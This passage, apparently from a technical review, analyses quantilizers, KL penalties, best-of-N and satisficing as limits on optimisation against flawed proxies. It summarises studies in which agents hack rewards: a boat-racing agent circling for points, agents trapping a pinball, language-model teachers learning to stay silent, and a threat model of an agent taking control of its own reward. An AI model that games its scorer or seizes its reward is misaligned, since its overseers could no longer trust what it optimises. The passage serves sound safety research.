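Which row is realistic? *When to use quantilization* considers it unrealistic to put a limit on harms, since actions can have enormous effects in either direction. For a fully general, autonomous task it recommends the last row, because even ordinary actions can have complex effects far into the future. For narrower tasks it leaves the question open, and lists what quantilizing would need:

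- A result slightly better than a person's has to be enough.
- The designer has to put everything important into either the proxy or the demonstrations.
- The system must not make large, unmeasured benefits rarer.
- The proxy has to reward departures from imitation enough to make them worthwhile.

The third condition is the hardest to check, because nobody measures the benefits in question.

### An unsafe base and rare catastrophes

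Quantilizing is only safe relative to its base distribution. If people take a harmful action 1% of the time and it has the highest proxy score, a 1% quantilizer takes it every time. MIRI warns that the method depends strongly on how the designer specifies the base. A base built from recorded human behaviour may still be unsafe, since people may behave badly under the conditions in which the system will operate. A learned imitator adds its own errors, and may give strange actions more probability than any person would.

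Rare actions can also make the guarantee inadequate in practice, even though it still holds mathematically. Suppose one plan in a million is catastrophic and scores well on the proxy. A 0.1% quantilizer picks such a plan one time in a thousand. That may be acceptable if the harm is a mistaken stock purchase, but not if it is a pandemic. The risk depends on the base probability multiplied by the size of the harm, and people have little data on either for events that have never happened.

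A designer can make catastrophes less likely by raising $q$, but this also reduces the expected proxy score. If people succeed at a task only one time in a million, $q$ has to be about that small for the quantilizer to do it reliably. The quantilizer could then be up to about a million times as likely as people to take a harmful action. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to tasks that skilled people sometimes do very well than to tasks that no one can do.

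### Many steps

The bound applies to a single choice. If the agent quantilizes separately at each of $T$ steps, each step can make an action up to $1/q$ times as likely, so a sequence of actions can become up to $1/q^T$ times as likely. With a $q$ of 10%, this factor is 10 after one step, 100,000 after five and 10 billion after ten. To keep it at 10 over 100 steps, the agent would need a $q$ of about 97.7% at each step, which is close to pure imitation.

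Suppose the trading program decides once a minute whether to buy or sell. Human traders do each half the time, and the proxy slightly favours selling. A single sale is harmless, but ten in a row cause a crash. Traders choosing independently would sell ten times in a row in one ten-minute period out of 1,024. A program that applies a 50% quantilizer every minute always sells, so it causes a crash in every ten-minute period.

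The program could instead quantilize once over all 1,024 possible ten-minute sequences. With the same $q$ of 50%, ten sales in a row would have a probability of 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%. The original bound then applies, but the program has to rank whole sequences, whose number doubles with every extra minute.

Quantilizing step by step is less dangerous when the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each step and earlier choices don't affect later situations. The expected harm from each step, and therefore the total, is then at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base distribution. The crash doesn't meet these conditions because its harm comes from the combination of sales. MIRI reports that Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

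### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations, treating each whole attempt as a single choice. The proxy in each task rewarded something the designer didn't want. The method ranked the recorded attempts by this proxy, kept the top fraction, and trained a network to imitate them by behavioural cloning.

| Task | Proxy | True goal | What the maximiser did |
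|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | Being far to the right at each step | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper: make a one-legged robot move forward | Average forward lean | Stay up and travel far | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

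The experimenter recorded 901 attempts at Mountain Car by playing it manually. Carey and a student volunteer recorded more than 3,700 for Hopper in about four hours. The 380 attempts at Video Pinball came from an existing collection of Atari games. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the attempts and with a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy. The results cover $q$ values of 50%, 25%, 10% and 1%, with five training runs each.

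The quantilizers did better than the maximiser on the true goal in all three tasks. This was easy to achieve, since Carey had chosen proxies that a maximiser could exploit. The quantilizers improved substantially on plain imitation only on Hopper, with a $q$ of 1%. Larger values of $q$ made little difference there, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but it outperformed the imitation baseline only on Hopper.

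The quantilizers did best on Hopper, which also differs from what the theory predicts. The quantilizer has a guarantee only on Video Pinball, because that is the only one of the three tasks where hidden benefits are limited (it has no hidden benefits).

Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while the trained ones had only a sample of the base distribution and imitated it imperfectly. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. The top 1% contains nearly 40 attempts for Hopper but only about four for Video Pinball, which is very little for a network learning from images. Lowering $q$ on Video Pinball also had no clear effect on the proxy score. Those networks apparently failed to learn what made the best attempts better, so the results provide little evidence about whether quantilizing works when the imitation is accurate.

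### Quantilising when the reward is corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe a false reward in some states. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper proves that if any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst agent. An agent can do better only if the corruption is limited in some way.

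Their quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. It uses a reward threshold instead of a fixed $q$, and its base distribution is uniform over states. It is therefore a satisficer that chooses at random, and its safety depends on how many good states there are.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and $m$ of the $n$ states are corrupt. The proof requires that the agent can reach any state and stay in it, and that for every level $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below it. At least $(1-\delta)n$ states then qualify. In the worst case, all $m$ corrupt states are among them and are worth nothing, so the expected true reward is at least

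$$\delta\left(1-\frac{m}{(1-\delta)\,n}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt{m/n}$, which limits the average regret per step to $1-(1-\sqrt{m/n})^2$. With one corrupt state among 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97 and at least 32 states qualify. The agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time, and its average regret is at most about 0.06. A maximiser's regret can be close to 1 under the same conditions. Randomness helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones with the highest observed reward. If corruption were random across states, choosing at random would not help.

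Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and its empty tiles were worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, mostly picks the action with the highest estimated reward. Its softmax version picks at random but favours higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs, except for the last row, which is calculated from the agent's definition.

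| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Uniform choice among qualifying tiles | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Quantilising clearly helped when there were several goals. The results varied a lot between runs, as expected when an agent picks one tile and stays on it. With only one goal, two of the three results were far below what the definition implies. At each of these thresholds, the goal and the corrupt tile are the only tiles that qualify, so the threshold should make no difference. The program may not have followed the definition exactly. The grid also doesn't meet the condition that good states are common, so it doesn't test the bound.

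Whether randomising helps depends on what the agent randomises over. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state. Choosing an action at random nearly always leads to the corrupt state, while choosing between the two states at random picks the good one half the time. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies can fail in the same way as choosing among actions, because many of those policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state.

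In most tasks, an agent can't earn a high reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues define a general quantilizer for these tasks, which chooses among policies with separate sources of reward. They consider it impractical because it needs too much data, memory and computation. Its bound can also be much weaker when the agent spends most of its time moving between rewarding states.

They expect the approach to help with some known failures. In a boat-racing game, a reinforcement learner found that circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets scored about 20% more than winning the race. An agent that accepted about that much less observed reward could choose from a wide range of winning policies instead. They tested the agent only on the grid, so this is speculation.

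## Limits on optimisation in language models

Developers first train a language model to imitate mostly human text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of it. They then push the model towards answers that score well on a proxy. The initial model can serve as a base distribution, and limiting how far the finished system departs from it is the closest method in everyday use to a quantilizer. The two most common ways to do this are the KL penalty, which applies during training, and best-of-N, which applies when the model answers.

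### The KL penalty

The penalised objective is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises it has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective. For any policy $\pi$,

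$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. Training only approximates $\pi^*$. Nobody can sample from it exactly, because that would mean summing over every possible continuation of a text, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

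Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, and the rarest kind gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer.

| Answer | Score | Starting model | KL penalty, β = 2 | KL penalty, β = 1 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 73.5% | 19.5% | 18.5% |
| Careful | 2 | 9.9% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 79.9% |
| Exploits the scorer | 8 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 64.6% | 1.6% |

Halving $\beta$ turns the exploit from a rare answer into the usual one. As in the trading example, a high enough score can outweigh a very low starting probability. A designer can limit this by bounding the score. If all scores lie within a range of width $R$, no answer becomes more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was at the start. Wang and colleagues describe methods that do roughly this, using a bounded reward that rises more slowly near the top.

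### Best-of-N

Best-of-N doesn't change the model, only which of its answers the user sees. To return a particular answer $y$, it has to draw $y$ at least once in N tries, so

$$P(\text{returns } y)\;\le\;1-\big(1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^N\;\le\;N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

No answer can become more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw, however high its score. This is the quantilizer's cap with $q=1/N$, and the bound on hidden cost follows in the same way. The cap also holds for any other rule that picks one of the N draws. In the table, it keeps the exploit at 1.6%, and would do so even if the exploit scored 80 instead of 8.

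Best-of-N optimises slightly less strongly than the matching quantilizer, which has $q=1/N$. Khalaf and colleagues rank answers by their score percentile $u$, from 0 to 1, which gives best-of-N a density of $N u^{N-1}$. This density reaches N only at $u=1$. A 10% quantilizer always picks from the top tenth of answers, while best-of-10 does so about 65% of the time. If no scores tie, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the starting model is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for N = 16, compared with about 2.8 for the quantilizer with $q=1/16$.

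The KL penalty did much worse in the table largely because it depends on the size of the scores, while best-of-N depends only on their ranking. If developers first convert scores to percentiles, as Khalaf and colleagues assume, the two methods give nearly the same results. They also propose best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-N that draws a random number of candidates. For the same average percentile, its divergence from the starting model is within 0.007 of the lowest possible. A KL penalty on percentiles with $\beta=0.1$ makes no answer more than about ten times as likely as it was under the starting model. Khalaf and colleagues convert the scores for convenience, but doing so also removes the penalty's sensitivity to extreme scores.

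Like the quantilizer's bound, the cap of N covers a single selection, and it multiplies when an agent selects again at every step.

### Why a learned imitator is a weak anchor

These limits measure departure from the starting model, which only approximates human behaviour. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes a KL limit unreliable for controlling a capable agent.

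Part of the problem is that KL divergences don't combine like distances. Suppose a demonstrator never takes a certain action, an imitator takes it 1% of the time, and an agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is about 0.01, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. Training heavily penalises an imitator for ruling out actions the demonstrator takes, but hardly penalises it for leaving a little probability on actions the demonstrator never takes.

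An imitator has good reason to leave that probability. The demonstrator's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is uncertain, so a careful imitator spreads probability over several possible actions. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal version of this caution, called Solomonoff induction, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator's behaviour. A hypothesis that takes $n$ bits to write as a program starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. The proof runs as follows.

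1. Take any hypothesis, and any event that has never yet happened, such as the agent being about to email the White House.
2. Construct a twin of the hypothesis. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens, and afterwards predicts that the demonstrator will follow a plan that earns close to the maximum reward.
3. The twin's program is only $\Delta$ bits longer, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
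4. Until the event happens, both make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes this ratio.
5. When the event happens, the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight. An agent that switches to their plan therefore has a KL divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits from the imitator over the rest of its life.

The extra length is

$$\Delta=d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi),$$

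where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the agent's utility function, $E$ is the event, and $v$ is the level of utility the plan has to exceed. The last term is the length of a program for the product of $v$ and $\xi$, the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers a search procedure and a few lines of logic.

If the twins hold a thousandth of the weight, for example, switching adds at most 6.9 nats (natural-logarithm units) of KL divergence, however long the plan lasts. An agent that maximises reward within that limit will then get at least as much reward as the plan would provide, even if the demonstrator would never behave this way.

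More demonstrations barely help, because they matter only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The imitator is ideal. Solomonoff induction is not computable, and no language model works this way.
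- The event is new, and the bound is only tight if the event and the utility function are simple to describe.
- The limit applies to the total divergence over the agent's remaining life.
- The plan is close to optimal according to the imitator's own predictions of how the world responds.

The theorem alone doesn't show that the plan is harmful. To conclude that, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent can get near-maximal reward only by doing something unsafe, such as taking control of its own reward, and that it is clever enough to realise this. They consider the first assumption fairly plausible. A weaker agent might never find the plan. The last term in $\Delta$ is also hard to estimate. One can choose $v$ to make the product simple, but this may require settling for a plan further from the maximum.

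A hard cap on how much likelier an agent can make a plan guards against dangerous plans better here than a KL budget does, but it can still fail. Suppose the imitator gives a dangerous plan a probability of one in a million. A KL budget of 10 nats allows an agent to follow the plan about 76% of the time. A quantilizer with the same divergence can make the plan at most about 22,000 times likelier, which raises its probability to 2.2%. But if the imitator gives the plan a probability of one in a thousand, the quantilizer could follow it every time.

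Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. They prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. With a limit of 1%, the agent could take an action 1% of the time that the demonstrator never takes. Any finite limit on KL divergence from a perfect copy would rule that action out.

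### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the original model wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent tried to maximise the total score before the transcript reached 256 tokens.

They had trouble with the usual penalty per token because the reward outweighed it once the agent found a good enough strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They instead built a policy whose total divergence from the original model could not exceed a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. They ran three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

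The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher is usually followed by an empty line from the student, which the classifier rates as neutral, at 0.5. Empty lines are short, so many fit into one conversation, and the agents switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. They used most of their 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, the original model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost none. The agents with 10 nats did the same with only moderate success.

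GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Longer conversations with the same total budget did not bring the agents closer to the original model, even though the average divergence per token fell. Empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations when the budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

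They also argue that the agents moved further from real teachers than from the model. A policy that is always silent can stay within 10 nats of the model only if the model gives silence a probability of at least one in 22,026, and they doubt that so large a share of real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with nothing. They are guessing, since they did not examine the training data. Text from the internet includes blank templates and broken transcripts, so silence may be more common there than in classrooms. The calculation is also weaker because the 10-nat agents were not always silent.

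The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour and keep it there while diverging little from the imitator's own predictions, but it doesn't test the rest of the theorem. The agent's silence was not a response to a new event, and although silence probably earned close to the maximum reward, that is not why it is simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that both the model and the training were too weak to show the full failure.

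### An imitator that asks for help

They propose using a pessimistic imitator instead, which Cohen developed with other colleagues in 2022. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

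Suppose three hypotheses about a driver at an unfamiliar road sign have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Action | Hypothesis A (50%) | Hypothesis B (30%) | Hypothesis C (20%) | Ordinary Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 90% | 70% | 80% | 82% | 70% |
| Swerve | 10% | 30% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Honk | 0% | 0% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 30% |

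If hypothesis C is true, the driver never swerves, but the ordinary imitator still assigns swerving a 14% probability, which an optimiser could amplify, while the pessimistic imitator assigns it zero. In general, if the true hypothesis $\mu$ is in the set, the pessimistic probability of every action is at most the demonstrator's own. An agent therefore diverges at least as much from the pessimistic imitator as from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first divergence also limits the second.

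The true hypothesis stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the threshold $\alpha$ for keeping a hypothesis is below $\delta$ times the true hypothesis's starting weight. If the shortest accurate program for the demonstrator takes 1,000 bits, that starting weight is $2^{-1000}$, so the imitator must keep hypotheses with almost no weight, and any one of them can rule out an action.

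Requests for help become rarer. The sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, so the probability can't stay above any fixed level forever. But the total number of requests may keep growing. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ satisfies this condition and gives about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group when a catastrophe is possible, because the models may all miss the same hypothesis. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far the agent can surpass people.

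Neural networks can also fail in the opposite way, by making overconfident predictions in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose imitator predicts a normal distribution over movements. Away from the demonstrations, the predicted standard deviation shrank almost to zero. The KL penalty includes the squared gap between the agent's average movement and the imitator's, divided by twice the imitator's variance. With a gap of 0.5, this term is 0.5 if the imitator's standard deviation is 0.5, and 50 if it is 0.05. Such a large penalty pulls the agent towards the imitator's bad guesses and makes training unstable.

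Rudner and colleagues fixed this with an imitator whose uncertainty grows as situations get less like the demonstrations, and their agents learned much better on walking and hand-manipulation tasks. But this also loosens the limit in unfamiliar situations, where Cohen and colleagues most want it to hold. A pessimistic imitator would address both problems by asking for help in those situations, though someone would have to be available to help.

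### Softer and more cautious selection

Developers can also select less aggressively when the model answers. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N and best-of-Poisson, the expected true quality of the result either changes in one direction throughout or has a single turning point as selection gets stronger. Reward hacking is the case in which quality rises to a peak and then falls. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows quality to keep rising indefinitely.

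A simple example shows the peak. Suppose each answer's true quality equals its score percentile, except that the top 1% of answers exploit the scorer and are worth nothing. The average quality of best-of-N is then

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,(0.99)^{N+1}.$$

This is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.81 for N = 10, 0.59 for N = 50 and 0.36 for N = 100. The best N is about 10, and beyond that, extra candidates mostly raise the chance of finding an exploit.

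Soft best-of-N uses the same number of candidates as ordinary best-of-N but favours the high-scoring ones less strongly. It picks candidate $i$, with score $r_i$, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and $\lambda=1$, the probabilities are about 9%, 24% and 67%. At $\lambda=0$ all candidates are equally likely, which is the same as using the model without selection. As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

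Khalaf and colleagues wrote a procedure, HedgeTune, that finds the best N or $\lambda$. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy misleading for the highest-scoring ones. When the top 5% were misleading, tuned soft selection gained about 10% in true reward over best-of-N from about N = 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons, a quarter of them mislabelled in some runs. HedgeTune found the peak when true reward rose and then fell, but when a reward model was misleading throughout, the best setting was no selection.

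HedgeTune needs a sample of true scores to find the peak. Developers might get these from a slower, better judge, but that judge would also be a proxy. In the realistic test, the "true" score also came from a reward model.

Another option is to distrust scores for unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its prediction error $e(y)$ tends to be larger on unusual answers, so they select the candidate with the highest

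$$r(y)-\lambda\,e(y).$$

They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with up to 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
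| Low prediction error only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Combining the two reduced the losses on every task. Yu and colleagues say accuracy on GSM8K kept improving with N, but their table shows it falling slightly after its peak. On the two harder tasks, the best method did not use the reward model and picked the most typical answer, so caution seems to have helped there mainly by cancelling out the reward model's bad scores.

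The prediction error also seems to reflect formatting. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest was wrong and missed the required format, and the combined score ranked it near the bottom. In another example, on a different question, the answer with the highest combined score was right and followed the format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from formatting. An exploit that looks typical would get no penalty. The proof of an advantage over best-of-N covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards. A more accurate predictor didn't help, because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

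The harm is easier to see in robots, since a simulator can show what an action does. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, used a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Its tasks included putting an apple on a plate without touching obstacles or a simulated human hand. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score.

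Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely. Selecting from 75 candidates with an accurate simulator raised this to 49.8%. The researchers then added errors to the scoring simulator and compared ordinary selection with soft selection at four strengths.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Best-of-75, safe completion | Best soft selection from 75, safe completion |
|---|---|---|
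| Random error in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |

For the two errors in the arm's response, soft selection gained about 8 to 9 percentage points over no selection, though the softest setting lost most of that gain. Soft selection helped little with errors in object positions. Its advantage over ordinary best-of-75 is less certain, because each figure comes from 600 attempts and has a 90% interval of roughly 3 points either way. The researchers also picked the best of four settings after seeing the results. Soft selection with a faulty simulator beat ordinary selection with an accurate one. This may be chance, or the score itself may be a flawed proxy, since it covers only the next five control steps.

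Performance on some individual tasks got worse with more candidates. On one group of obstacle tasks with errors in object positions, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 raised the average predicted score from 0.182 to 0.202, but the accurate score fell slightly and safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50. Khattar and colleagues chose this group after seeing the results. Across all 60 tasks and the three errors, selecting from 75 candidates gave 47.0% safe completions, still slightly better than no selection.

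### Maximising one reward within limits on the others

Developers often score a language model's answers on several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and usually maximise a weighted sum of the scores. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) instead proposes SITAlign, which maximises one score and only requires the others to reach a threshold, one of the meanings of "satisficing". The paper's motivation is that reaching a threshold may be enough. Among a 7-billion-parameter model's answers that scored at least −12 for harmlessness, on a scale from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged over 90% to be harmless.

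SITAlign works as the model writes, without retraining it. At each token it solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q_1]-\beta_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q_i]\ge\beta_i\ \text{ for } i\ge 2,$$

where $Q_i$ is the final score the model expects on measure $i$ after choosing a token, $\beta_1$ is the weight of the penalty and the other $\beta_i$ are thresholds. The solution has the same form as before, with a combined score in the exponent:

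$$\pi(z)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta_1}\sum_i\lambda_i Q_i(z)\Big),\qquad \lambda_1=1.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the weight of the penalty for falling short of a threshold. It is zero if the model exceeds the threshold. So SITAlign also maximises a weighted sum, but the thresholds determine the weights, which can change from token to token. Computing the exact weights and expected scores would take too long, so the method uses a quadratic approximation for the weights and estimates the scores by completing the text after each of ten candidate tokens.

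The threshold applies only to an average. Suppose three options are equally likely at the start, with $\beta_1=1$ and a harmlessness threshold of −12.

| Option | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Probability with no threshold | Probability with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but harmful | 3 | −20 | 70.5% | 30.5% |
| Helpful and fairly safe | 2 | −10 | 25.9% | 51.9% |
| Refusal | 0 | −4 | 3.5% | 17.6% |

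The weight on harmlessness that meets the threshold is about 0.15. Average harmlessness is then exactly −12, but the model still gives the harmful answer almost a third of the time. A developer who wants every answer to meet the threshold would have to reject answers individually.

The paper proves two kinds of bound. One concerns how much SITAlign loses, compared with the ideal solution, through its approximations. The loss from approximate prices, for instance, is at most

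$$\Lambda\,(\beta_1 L_{\log}L_Z+\beta_{\max}),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the largest size the prices can have, the two $L$ terms measure how quickly the normalising factor and its logarithm can change, and $\beta_{\max}$ is the highest threshold. This loss combines the main score with the shortfalls, so a small value doesn't guarantee that the model meets any particular threshold.

The other bound limits the departure from the starting model over a whole answer of $T$ tokens:

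$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\Big(\frac1\alpha+\frac{T}{\beta_1}\Big)\Lambda\,r_{\max},$$

where $\alpha$ is another penalty weight and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. The bound grows with the length of the answer. With every other quantity equal to 1, an answer of 100 tokens could diverge by up to 101 nats. A budget of 20 nats was enough for the agents in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues to stop talking, so this bound offers little protection against a flawed score.

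In the tests, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, and a method's score was how often it won or tied. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, SITAlign's helpfulness score was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, which maximises a weighted combination. The advantage was about 10% when the second measure was humour.

SITAlign had to win or tie only half the time on harmlessness, and MOD did better on that measure. SITAlign gave up some harmlessness for more helpfulness, as its designers intended, but MOD could make a similar trade with different weights. A fairer comparison would set both methods to the same level of harmlessness and compare their helpfulness.

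SITAlign still maximises the main score, helpfulness, as hard as the KL penalty allows, so exploiting a flaw in that score is rewarded as much as before. The other scores can be exploited as well. Khattar and colleagues tried a rule that discards every action a faulty simulator predicts to be unsafe, then picks the remaining action with the most progress. With errors in object positions, the number of unsafe actions it chose rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger pool contains more unsafe actions that look safe. Part of the rise may be because the count for 5 candidates leaves out 268 decisions in which no candidate looked safe. The SITAlign paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation and recommends studying it.

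## Does learning to be acceptable limit optimisation?

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that satisficing may partly solve the safety problems of strong optimisation, and mentions quantilizers as an example. Shah and colleagues also describe MinSubFI in terms of satisficing, but they present it as a way to satisfy demonstrators and don't claim that it makes a system less likely to exploit a flawed goal. Most of the argument below about whether it does is an inference from the published formulas.

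*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an agent by its value function $g$, an initial distribution $p$ over states of the world, and its optimising power $k\ge 0$. Together these determine a distribution over outcomes, $\Omega_k(g,p)$. A designer can try to make the system safer by improving $g$, so that it is a better proxy for what people want, or by keeping $k$ low, so that outcomes stay close to $p$. A quantilizer limits $k$. Subdominance changes $g$, but it is less clear whether it also limits $k$.

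The case that it does rests on three claims:

1. Once the imitator meets the standard, further improvement earns nothing.
2. Training can reach the standard.
3. Doing very well on one feature can't make up for doing harm on another.

### When improvement stops paying

The first claim is true if the slopes are fixed. With a slope of 1, an imitator that beats every demonstration by at least 1 on every feature has a subdominance of zero, whether its lead is 1 or 1,000. A reward-maximiser such as T-REX would still gain from the larger lead.

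But these methods usually learn the slopes, and the full objective includes a penalty on steep ones. Suppose there is one feature and one demonstration, and the imitator's lead is $g$ (here a distance, not the value function above). A slope of at least $1/g$ brings the subdominance to zero, and the penalty favours the smallest slope that does so. With the penalty as Shah and colleagues print it, the best slope is exactly $1/g$ whenever $g>\lambda/2$, which leaves a total loss of

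$$\frac{\lambda}{2g}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is 0.05 for a lead of 1, 0.025 for a lead of 2 and 0.005 for a lead of 10. A larger lead always lowers the loss, but by less and less. Ziebart and colleagues square the slope in their penalty, so the loss becomes $\lambda/(2g^2)$ once $g^2\ge\lambda$. Memarrast and colleagues use a penalty that gives a loss of $\lambda/g$ once $g>\lambda$.

Whether training acts on this depends on the implementation. Memarrast and colleagues include the penalty in the signal that updates their classifier, so training keeps pushing it to extend the lead. MinSubFI's published algorithm uses only the negative subdominance as the policy's reward, so once a policy beats every demonstration by enough, its reward stays at zero. The first claim therefore holds for MinSubFI's algorithm as published, but not for the objective it is meant to minimise.

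The second claim is weaker because the standard is high. Suppose several pilots land between 2 and 8 metres from the pad, and all of them would accept 10. A satisficer given that limit could stop improving at 10. MinSubFI isn't given the limit, so it keeps improving until it beats the landing at 2. In the published experiments it seldom got that far. On at least three of the five tasks, even the best variant dominated fewer than half the demonstrations, so at the end of training the objective still favoured policies with lower costs.

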